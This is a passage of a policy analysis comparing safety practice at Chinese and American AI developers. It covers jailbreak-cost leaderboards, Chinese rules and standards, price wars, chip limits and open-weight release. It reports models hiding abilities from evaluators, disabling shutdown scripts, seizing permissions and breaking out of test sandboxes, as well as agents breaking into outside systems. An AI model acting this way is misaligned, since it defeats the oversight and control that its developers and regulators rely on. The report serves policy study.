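| Company practice, July 2026 | 1.78 | 1.33 | 0.74 (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek) |

Labenz's claim holds up fairly well for how models behave. Leaving out OpenAI and Anthropic removes about 60% of the difference on HarmBench and all of it in EuroSafeAI's scores. The claim holds up less well for company practice, where leaving them out removes about a third of the difference in 2025 and a little under half in 2026. Google DeepMind accounts for more than half of the difference that remains in 2026. The averages for model behaviour include only one Chinese company, and DeepSeek was probably at a disadvantage in the HELM comparison because R1 was older than the American models.

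FAR.AI has since found large differences in how well American companies' safeguards withstand attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four American models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. The estimate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was under $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, it was $58 for all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone.

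That comparison included no Chinese models. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI ranks them as easier to break than Gemini and Grok, according to the Cognitive Revolution, and the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro fit this ranking. But FAR.AI tested those two models by a different procedure and didn't calculate a comparable cost, so the gap between Grok and Kimi could be small. The strongest American safeguards can fail too. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team, which has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic, broke every frontier model it tested, though the attacks had become much harder.

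Some rankings place Chinese models above OpenAI's. In one update of the security company F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), Alibaba's largest listed Qwen3.5 model scored 77.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65.4. The same Qwen model had scored 92.4 in the previous version. Alibaba can't alter weights that people have already downloaded, so the score probably fell because F5 changed its attacks. A ranking that changes this much with the choice of attacks is weak evidence about any one company, but it is a reason to doubt that every American model is safer than every Chinese one.

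Safeguards also differ widely among American companies. FAR.AI attributes the strongest ones to more than a year of steady investment, and says developers have publicly described their methods. Google had the money and expertise to do the same, and xAI operates in the same country as OpenAI and Anthropic, yet both released models whose safeguards were easy to break. A shortage of money or a national attitude to risk may still help explain why Chinese safeguards are weak, but a good explanation also has to account for why only two American companies built much stronger ones.

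## How the state defines safety and what companies leave to it

One explanation for the gap is that Chinese companies work on the kinds of safety the state asks for, and the state has asked for very little on catastrophic risk. If this is right, the companies' poor record on dangerous-capability testing is due more to what the state has told them to do than to their own attitudes, and they should start running frontier tests soon after officials require them.

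### *Anquan*, development and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI for his newsletter ChinAI, usually renders it as "safety/security". A large *anquan* team at a Chinese company may keep out hackers, protect personal data, remove banned content or study alignment, and the team's name doesn't show which.

The standards committee TC260 uses *anquan* just as broadly. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists invented facts, biased algorithms, poisoned training data and models that deceive their testers as risks inherent in AI, along with foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips and software. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, names ideological security, cognitive warfare and cultural diversity among the Chinese concerns missing from American documents.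 A company can therefore do a great deal of *anquan* work without testing whether its model helps with biological weapons.

Officials usually pair security with development. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September 2026 that Beijing puts equal emphasis on the two, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, denied at Davos that security and development conflict. He compared AI to driving on a highway, where a driver needs working brakes before accelerating.

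Pairing development with security doesn't tell a company what to do when the two conflict. TC260 gives them equal weight but in the same sentence calls innovation and development the "first priority". Since early 2026 the government has also pushed companies to integrate AI into every industry, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. If a company held back a model because of a risk no regulator had mentioned, both it and competitors that released quickly could defend their decisions with the same official language.

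### How a public AI service gets approved

China's main binding rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically every general chatbot, the company has to go through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before launch. The process has roughly five steps:

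1. The company prepares a safety assessment using a TC260 standard. It checks samples of its training data, compiles at least 10,000 keywords for filtering and writes at least 2,000 test questions.
2. The company tests the model. At least 90% of its answers to a sample of the questions must be acceptable. On separate question sets, it must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the harmless ones.
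3. The company sends the assessment, the keywords, the test questions and its rules for labelling data to the CAC's provincial office.
4. Provincial officials review the documents, test the model themselves and forward the application to the CAC in Beijing.
5. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public register and the company can launch. The company must then keep monitoring the output and correct the model if it produces illegal content.

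Most of this work concerns political content. The standard also covers discrimination, commercial misconduct, privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. It doesn't require a company to test whether its model helps a novice make a pathogen or whether an agent resists shutdown.

The rules apply to services because regulators were mainly worried about what a large audience would see, as they had been with earlier online products. The measures exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public. This suits the development goal, since companies can train and experiment without asking permission, but it also leaves several activities that matter for catastrophic risk outside the rules. A company needs no approval under these rules to train a model with dangerous capabilities or to run agents on its own network. Publishing weights for others to download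 probably does not count as offering a service either.

Companies take the approval process seriously. According to CNA, they delayed chatbot launches for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the rules, and released several major products once the rules were in force. So the state can delay a launch, but it hasn't used this power to make companies test for dangerous capabilities.

### The division-of-labour hypothesis

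A stronger version of this explanation is that setting standards is the government's job, so a company that publishes its own frontier safety framework oversteps. Such a framework states which dangers matter and how much risk is tolerable, questions that Chinese officials may regard as theirs to answer. A company that published one would also be telling its regulator in writing that its products might become dangerous.

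The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect because the hypothesis concerns companies' motives, but it fits how officials describe the system. According to OhmyNews, the CAC gives direction and TC260 brings together 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write a framework. National standards then develop the framework's ideas, industry rules add detail to the standards, and companies apply the rules. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, gives government departments the task of improving rules and standards, and companies the task of building safety requirements into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal.

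However, the same report gives companies the main responsibility for safety, which a company could cite as a reason to do more than the standards require. Some companies also help write the standards. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments of TC260's second framework. A company with strong views on catastrophic risk can therefore argue for them inside the committee, where outsiders won't hear about it.

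The government may in turn be relying on the companies. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an institute of AI governance, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming (adversarial testing). She said the system relies mostly on researchers to behave ethically and to tell the government promptly about problems. If both she and the division-of-labour hypothesis are right, the government and the companies are each leaving frontier risk to the other.

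### Three TC260 frameworks

Catastrophic risk appeared in Chinese standards work well before it appeared in binding rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that after issuing the rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to write more binding law and kept its influence through TC260's yearly framework updates.

According to AI Safety in China, TC260 published the first version of its AI safety framework on 9 September 2024, at a forum during the CAC's yearly cybersecurity week. The committee wrote that it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. CNA identifies this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese AI safety framework.

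In the second version, released in September 2025, TC260 added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and adopted "trusted application, preventing loss of control" as a principle. Sheehan and Singer note that it also raises concerns about open-source models and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The committee introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the grade depends on where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The first two criteria concern deployment, and they suit a medical chatbot better than an open-weight model, whose most dangerous user may be unknown to the developer.

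TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, again under the CAC's guidance, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. Much of it reads like a summary of recent alignment research. TC260 describes models that took system permissions without authorisation, hid their abilities from evaluators or disabled the script meant to shut them down. It also describes a model that broke out of its test environment and into real outside systems to improve its score. TC260 names no company, but this closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the preface, TC260 adds that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively and that humans may fail to predict or control the speed and direction of this process.

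The committee commits to studying norms on catastrophic risk that countries could agree on, but this does not tell companies which tests to run. A section chief at a CAC technical centre told 央广网 that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Another expert described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators applied this system to dangerous capabilities, Chinese companies would have to show their results to someone, though not necessarily to the public.

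### CAICT's priorities and benchmark

TC260 works under the CAC, but the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also has a large role in AI testing. In November 2025 the ministry's think tank, CAICT, published a report that ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gave high priority to severe, likely harms that current systems already cause, medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, and medium-to-low priority to loss of control over artificial general intelligence.

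CAICT rated the potential harm from loss of control as very high, but thought it was unlikely in the near term and that the technology was immature. It recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This low ranking is a judgement about timing, and CAICT could raise it as models improve. The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks at all, which is harder to explain. AI Safety in China found this surprising because CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance.

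CAICT also compared safety tests in the report and found that foreign evaluators focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluators focus on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values. This fairly directly supports the explanation that the state defines safety, because CAICT runs such tests and helps set the standards.

Still, CAICT had tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai to see whether they would help with cyberattacks. In one set of tests, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used more advanced attacks. CAICT rated two models high risk and nine medium risk. As ChinAI notes, CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a customer who read the report might not learn which models to avoid.

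CAICT's first AI Safety Benchmark, in April 2024, included tests of whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity. ChinAI found that the update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations, which are facts a model makes up. CAICT widened the programme in February 2026 when it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which adds a category for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

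The new benchmark is still mostly a plan. CAICT's first results for 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices, and the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new framework. AI Safety in China could not say when CAICT would test for the full set of frontier risks. Registration is also voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

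### From agent guidelines to a mandatory standard

Regulators have moved faster on AI agents, partly because of OpenClaw, agent software that spread rapidly in China early in 2026. On 5 February the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database about security weaknesses in some versions. By late March the national cyber emergency team and the Ministry of State Security had issued warnings too, and TC260 soon drafted a guide covering everything from installation to removal. In early February, 13 Chinese companies signed commitments on agent safety organised by an industry alliance.

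TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance." According to AI Safety in China, the committee's priorities for 2026 include agent safety, guardrails, data protection and services that imitate human personalities. None of these is specifically about catastrophic misuse.

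A 90-page TC260 report on agents is similarly practical, dealing mainly with data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also proposes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways to intervene in the system, as AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* points out. These measures could also help with an agent that tried to evade human control.

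In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are supposed to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Chinese officials have also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the world's first.

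Depending on what it requires, the mandatory standard could become the best test of whether Chinese companies do less visible work on catastrophic risk because they leave the definition of safety to the state. Requiring companies to log an agent's actions and limit its permissions would mostly improve engineering. Requiring them to test whether agents deceive evaluators or break out of a sandbox would make part of frontier-safety work a legal obligation in China.

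### Xi Jinping's speech and the meaning of "loss of control"

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control" and told the authorities to pay close attention to its intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. In the same speech, he urged the audience to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

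There are at least three ways to understand what Xi wanted to prevent. He could have meant an ordinary operational failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong files before anyone stops it. He could have meant technology escaping state control, which is how OhmyNews describes the Chinese view of AI risk in general. Or he could have meant what Western safety researchers usually mean, AI systems that humanity can no longer direct or stop.

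Xi's wording gives some support to the last of these. TC260 also uses the categories "intrinsic" and "derivative", and its derivative risks include AI escaping human control, as well as effects on society, the environment and ethics. TC260 adopted the principle of preventing loss of control in 2025, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website interpreted it as concerning threats to human survival. But TC260 also uses the principle to call for action against misbehaving agents, so "loss of control" can cover both.

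A developer worried about operational failures will work on permissions, logs and a reliable off switch. One that takes the survival reading seriously also needs to know whether the model would try to defeat those controls. On 1 September, a senior CAC official called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get round sandboxes and attack real systems, which suggests that regulators are now concerned about more than operational failures.

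### Which texts bind companies

Companies can ignore most of the texts that discuss catastrophic risk without breaking a rule.

| Text | Does it bind companies? | What it contains on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes, for public services | No required tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | Yes, but its AI clause adds no new duties | Nothing specific |
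| TC260 frameworks (2024–2026) | No | Misuse for weapons, loss of control; deception of evaluators from 2026 |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 (2026) | No, companies register by choice | Deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse |
| Joint policy on agents (May 2026) | Sets official expectations for developers, but no published pass mark | Operational loss of control |
| Mandatory standard for agents | Yes, once in force | Not yet settled |
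| Xi's speech (July 2026) | Not legally | AI must stay under human control |

AI Safety in China describes the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law as mainly a policy signal. Such signals influence companies more than their formal status suggests, because Chinese regulators have many informal ways to reward or punish a company. TC260's standard for generative AI services, for example, is formally voluntary, but it is very hard for a company to ignore because regulators use it to judge applications. TC260's frameworks could become similarly hard to ignore, and Sheehan and Singer thought the second one might preview future standards and possibly regulations.

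### Do companies wait for the state?

No binding Chinese rule yet requires tests for biological misuse or for models that resist control, so the explanation's main prediction remains untested. The delayed chatbot launches of 2023 show only that companies obey when they need permission to launch. American companies would probably have waited too if a regulator could have blocked their products.

The steps that Z.ai, ByteDance and Moonshot took in the autumn of 2026 are more informative. Concordia AI reported all three within two months of the CAC official's warning on 1 September, so the companies may have been responding to official concern before any rule forced them to. But news of escaped American agents also came out in those months, so the timing alone can't show that officials caused the change.

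Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments four months before TC260 published its first framework. If it had believed that only the state could set safety standards, it would have had little reason to promise foreign governments its own thresholds for intolerable risk. It then failed to publish those thresholds. It may have felt less free to publish them than to sign the commitments, or it may have neglected the work.

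DeepSeek went further in December 2026, when it published a summary of its own policy on systemic risk. The policy has three levels, which IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes:

- If a model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek may offer it as a service and release the weights.
- If it matches or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the global frontier, DeepSeek must analyse it against red lines, put strict safeguards in place and obtain explicit approval. Before releasing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
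- If it matches or beats the global frontier, DeepSeek must keep the weights private unless it can show an adequate safety margin below the red lines.

The policy is a serious problem for the strong version of the division-of-labour hypothesis. DeepSeek is partly state-owned and one of the most closely watched companies in China, yet it published its own conditions for releasing a model. Their weakness is that the level depends on what other models can do and not directly on how dangerous DeepSeek's model is. If another developer released a dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker one under its most lenient rules.

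The state may still have influenced the policy, since DeepSeek published it after the CAC had started to talk about frontier risks. European law may also have influenced it. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models, whereas TC260 writes of "catastrophic risk". A company with customers in Europe has reasons unrelated to the CAC to use European terms.

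One objection to this explanation is that nothing in these texts forbids a company from doing more than the state asks. TC260 lists deception and loss of control as real risks and gives developers responsibility for safety, so an official could hardly treat a private test for those risks as defiance. Publishing the results is less clearly safe for a company, as the disappearance of Z.ai's list of software vulnerabilities suggests. State control may therefore explain some of the silence about test results better than it explains missing tests or weak safeguards.

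OpenAI and Anthropic published their frameworks in 2023, before any law required them, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. DeepSeek published its policy three years after the first American frameworks, and the lack of a legal requirement does not explain the delay, since the American companies acted without one. Chinese companies have been equally free to test for dangerous capabilities, so something else must have made the work seem less worthwhile to them, or too expensive.

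## Price competition, scarce chips and open weights

Frontier-safety work takes money, computing power and time. Chinese start-ups are short of all three, and because they publish their weights, they benefit less from building safeguards. These economic pressures explain weak safeguards fairly well, but they are a less convincing reason for skipping tests, some of which would cost very little.

### Prices and losses

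Chinese developers have been undercutting one another's prices since 2024. They charge for their models mostly by the token, a short piece of text. In May 2026, while seeking investors, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026). *DeepSeek to maintain steep discounts* (Cheng, 2026) puts the new price at 3 yuan (about $0.44) per million tokens of input. The same amount of output cost 6 yuan (about $0.90), which The Standard's *DeepSeeks 75pc discount rocks the AI price war* compares with $12 to $25 for Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

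Other companies followed. The electronics maker Xiaomi cut one of its prices by 99%, which may be hard to sustain unless the extra users become paying customers, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek V4 Pushes China’s AI Rivals to Slash Prices*. At prices this low, a company can lose more money the more customers use its model, a dilemma that Yicai's *DeepSeek to Raise Prices as OpenAI Offers Latest Cut Amid Industry Shift* describes.

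By August the price war had become uneven. Semafor's *DeepSeek releases cheaper new AI model as China’s price war intensifies* (2026) reported that DeepSeek halved the price of its smaller V4-Flash model at the start of the month. Ten days later DeepSeek raised some V4-Pro rates by as much as 1,100%, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot were still cutting prices at the end of August, Mo and Baptista reported for Reuters.

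Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so both now publish accounts. The table uses each company's *Interim Results Announcement* (2026), with Z.ai's figures converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers. The adjusted loss leaves out items such as share-based pay and changes in the book value of investors' stakes.

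| First half of the year, $ million | Z.ai, 2025 | Z.ai, 2026 | MiniMax, 2025 | MiniMax, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28 | 142 | 30 | 117 |
| Gross profit | 14 | 37 | 4 | 21 |
| Research and development | 237 | 317 | 124 | 297 |
| Adjusted loss | 261 | 292 | 139 | 293 |

Both companies spent more than twice their revenue on research in the first half of 2026. Z.ai's ratio was even higher in 2025, when it spent 3.2 billion yuan on research and took in 724 million, according to Yicai's *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. Its net loss that year was 4.72 billion yuan, about 60% more than in 2024, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) attributes this mainly to research costs. MiniMax had no revenue in 2022 and only $79 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

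Customers don't pay for research on catastrophic risk, so its funding depends heavily on what investors and lenders reward. By April 2026, MiniMax's shares had risen 370% from their offer price and Z.ai's 700%, according to Fortune (2026). Z.ai tells its shareholders that the commercial value of advanced AI is a model's intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens customers use. Testing whether Z.ai's GLM models help novices make a pathogen doesn't increase either factor, at least in the short run.

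Z.ai's financial position is improving, though. Its average API price roughly doubled between January and the end of August, while usage grew more than fortyfold. The gross margin on its cloud business rose from slightly below zero to 24.6% in a year. If thin margins were the main obstacle to safety work, Z.ai should now be doing more of it than companies that are still cutting prices.

American companies also compete on price. OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that it was cutting the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of its most capable model, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). Both companies were responding partly to Chinese competitors, yet they had the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests that year. Their example shows that price competition need not end safety work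 at companies that already value it, but it may not apply to start-ups, because OpenAI and Anthropic are much larger businesses and built their safety teams before this price war reached them.

### Chips and release schedules

The United States has restricted China's access to the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. People at Shanghai's 2026 AI conference told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones. Chinese companies therefore still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia hardware, which they access through partners abroad.

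A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among training its next model, serving customers and other work, such as safety tests. Serving customers already strains the supply. DeepSeek had planned to double its prices at peak hours, according to Semafor, but put the plan on hold when it released the cheaper V4-Flash. Z.ai runs models on more than 100,000 Chinese chips and says their memory capacity and bandwidth are the main technical constraint.

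Several people told Graylin that chip restrictions harm safety because companies short of resources are more likely to cut corners. They argued that if safety were a real American priority, Washington would let China have more computing power. They may be right about the effect of scarcity, but they also want more chips, so their word alone is weak evidence that companies with more chips would do more safety testing.

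A rough calculation suggests that standard tests need very little computing power. If a company ran its model on 10,000 dangerous tasks and the model used a million tokens on each, the total would be 10 billion tokens, which would cost about $9,000 at DeepSeek's May price for output. Before releasing GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai let the public try it under a codename, and users went through more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. The tests would have used about 0.016% of that volume, and a programme a hundred times larger would have used about 1.6%.

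The figure of 10,000 tasks is an assumption, and some safety work needs far more computing power. Alignment researchers may have to train a model several times to see how a change in training affects its behaviour, using chips that the company also needs to train its next product. Chip scarcity could therefore plausibly explain why a company does little alignment research, but it is a weak explanation for not running existing tests on a finished model.

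Developers may be shorter of time than of chips. Z.ai released six versions of its main GLM model in about 11 months, and the extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 took one month. If Z.ai spent a month testing each version before release, testing would take nearly half the time between versions. A company could test one version while training the next, but the results would matter only if it were willing to stop a launch late in the process.

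Chips should become easier to get. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, expects Chinese developers to have more computing power at home and abroad by the end of 2026. Large Chinese companies are increasingly buying restricted Nvidia chips without intermediaries, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese-language technology news. If a lack of chips is holding back testing, these companies should start to publish more test results in 2027.

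### What a serious evaluation programme would cost

Alexander also estimates what it would cost a company to do its own testing for dangerous capabilities. He puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test advanced models, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries than nonprofits, so he rounds the total up to $25 million a year.

Alexander asked people who work at AI companies about this estimate. They thought the real cost would be about ten times higher, or 1% of the cost of training a model, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. He assumes OpenAI's GPT-6 will cost at least $25 billion to train, so 1% would be at least $250 million.

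The next table compares both figures with research budgets. The start-ups' yearly budgets are twice what they spent in the first half of 2026. The large group is hypothetical, with a budget roughly ten times MiniMax's.

| Company | Yearly research budget | Programme at $25 million | Programme at $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | $634 million | 3.9% | 39% |
| MiniMax | $594 million | 4.2% | 42% |
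| Hypothetical large group | $6 billion | 0.4% | 4.2% |

Four per cent of a research budget is a noticeable sum for a company that loses money, and for MiniMax it is more than half of gross profit at the early 2026 rate. A manager defending that spending to shareholders might well prefer to spend the money on more training. For the large group, $25 million is trivial. Even if its research budget were $2 billion, that would be only 1.25% of it.

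The $250 million column is almost certainly too pessimistic for a start-up. The people Alexander asked were thinking of training runs that cost tens of billions of dollars, where a month's delay is extremely expensive. If the cost is about 1% of the training budget, a start-up would pay a few million dollars. A good test costs a small company as much to build as a large one, but a start-up can use existing tests, including those from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI.

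Chinese salaries also make the $25 million estimate look high. MiniMax paid its 568 employees $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, including share-based pay, an annual rate of about $243,000 each. At that rate, a safety team of 20 would cost just under $5 million a year, or about 0.8% of the research budget, before computing power and outside experts. But the team would be 3.5% of the company's staff, and would probably include some engineers the company wanted for its next model.

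Some useful checks would cost even less. In an afternoon, a DeepSeek engineer could have tried the old public attack that FAR.AI later used on V4 Pro. A shortage of money doesn't explain why the company missed a known attack, though it does explain why a start-up has no in-house equivalent of METR.

### Why start-ups give their models away

A start-up with too few chips can't serve everyone who wants to use its model, which limits how much it can make by charging for each use. If it publishes the weights, other people supply the hardware. Fortune says this approach won DeepSeek, and later other Chinese companies, support from developers with few resources, particularly outside the United States and Europe. It also helped revive investors' interest in Chinese technology companies.

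According to Meinhardt and colleagues, companies hope that people who use their free models will later pay for other products and services. By March 2025, for instance, at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly built versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. Alibaba uses Qwen to bring customers to its cloud. Graylin found that general assistants earn little inside China, so demand from abroad has become the main source of growth. MiniMax gets 61% of its revenue from outside mainland China.

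Developers gain less from safeguards when they release a model's weights openly, because they can no longer monitor its use and users can remove its refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that removing refusals takes little money or effort, and that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it.

A strict filter can also drive away honest customers. A biology student tired of the refusals that Agarwal found on Moonshot's servers can switch to another company that hosts the same Kimi model, and so can an attacker. Moonshot would lose the student's business without stopping the attacker. OpenAI doesn't have this problem with its closed models because nobody else can offer them without its permission.

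Open release should make a careful company test a model more before release than a company with a closed model does, because it can't correct copies that people have already downloaded. Özcan and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice therefore encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks. A developer can also leave dangerous information out of the training data, which is harder for an attacker to reverse than training the model to refuse.

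Chinese companies haven't done so, probably because other people would suffer most of the damage if their models were misused. If someone in another country used DeepSeek's weights in an attack, DeepSeek might lose some of its reputation, but it would still have gained the users, publicity and investment that came from releasing the model. Testing would certainly cost the company money and might delay or prevent a release, and the company might not benefit from it.

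Z.ai disputes that safety and open release are just costs. In its filing, it argues that outsiders can't examine a model's safety without openness, and that openness won't last without safety. It says it works with outside security teams on red-teaming and gives only verified researchers access to the most sensitive cyber capabilities. Z.ai says that by the end of June, it and these teams had found 2,436 software vulnerabilities in 269 projects, and that 1,097 of the vulnerabilities were of medium or high severity.

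This is more safety work than the economic explanation would predict from a company with losses this large, although the figures are Z.ai's own. The work also has commercial value, because Z.ai is turning cybersecurity into a product and customers may trust its models more if outside bodies confirm the flaws the models find. Biology evaluations have no comparable market, so a company that pays for safety work only when it attracts customers will do more on cyber than on biological weapons or loss of control.

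### Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Meta

Lack of money does not seem to be the main problem. Alibaba has its own cloud and a research budget that could easily absorb a $25 million programme, but the Future of Life Institute gave it the same F for risk assessment as the start-ups Z.ai and DeepSeek. Meinhardt and colleagues found a section on safety evaluations in Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 and a 12-page safety report in DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1. For Alibaba's Qwen3, they mention only detailed benchmark results. The poorer companies seem to have published more about the safety of these particular models.

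Alibaba also provides a rough test of the open-weights argument. It offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, where it could filter and monitor all use. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the reason was commercial, because a large cloud company has the hardware to serve customers and other services to sell them. Alibaba returned to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8 and, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue that other hosts earn from them. Keeping a flagship closed evidently didn't lead Alibaba to publish a full set of dangerous-capability tests, since SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published one.

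ByteDance is even harder to explain economically. It is rich, and it serves its main Doubao models through its own app and cloud, so it can still filter and monitor them. Yet SemiAnalysis's finding also applies to ByteDance. Its new safety department could change this, but the company was rich long before it created the department, so something other than money must have changed.

DeepSeek could more credibly claim to be short of money until June 2026, when it raised 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to ETO, 30 billion yuan came from large institutional investors, including the Chinese government, and the founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept full voting control. A $25 million evaluation programme would cost about 0.3% of the money raised, and Liang could fund it without other shareholders' permission. Graylin adds that DeepSeek has no conventional business model and that its valuation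 is partly based on expected state support. DeepSeek is therefore under less pressure to make a profit than MiniMax or Z.ai.

The company has since published its policy on systemic risk. This is some evidence that a lack of resources had been holding it back, but writing a policy takes few resources. Published results from the tests the policy requires would be much better evidence that the new money had made a difference.

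Meta, a rich American company, has behaved in a similar way when publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4, its most advanced model family at the time, without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one. Neither a lack of money nor Chinese politics can explain this. Mistral, which also publishes weights, has a similarly poor record.

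These cases suggest that open release weakens the incentive to do safety work, regardless of country. They don't prove it, because most developers of open-weight models are also behind the frontier and may do less safety work for that reason alone. FAR.AI's cheap jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 show that closed release doesn't guarantee good safeguards.

### Why Beijing has tolerated open release

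Companies can respond to these incentives only while the government lets them publish weights. Graham Webster, who edits Stanford's DigiChina project, points out that Beijing could stop them by legal or other means. He concludes that officials didn't regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

Webster thinks officials see large benefits in open models. These models have put Chinese technology into products around the world, and may make people who build on it more favourable to China. Companies that use Qwen may also buy Chinese cloud services. Cheap open models put pressure on American companies' prices, and Beijing may welcome that pressure as a response to chip controls.

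Webster considers several dangers that might change officials' minds about open models, but he doubts that political dissent is one of them. People in China have to pass several layers of identity checks to reach a large audience online, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. Officials are probably confident that they could trace anyone who used an open model to organise a revolt.

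A cyberattack on China is a more serious possibility. If a Chinese company released a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, criminals or foreign states could use it against Chinese systems, and China's reputation would suffer if the model caused a disaster elsewhere. But Webster notes that China was already vulnerable to sabotage and espionage by skilled foreign states. A new model makes a decisive difference only to attackers who have the skill, computing power and motive but can't succeed with existing tools. Officials may not know how many such attackers there are.

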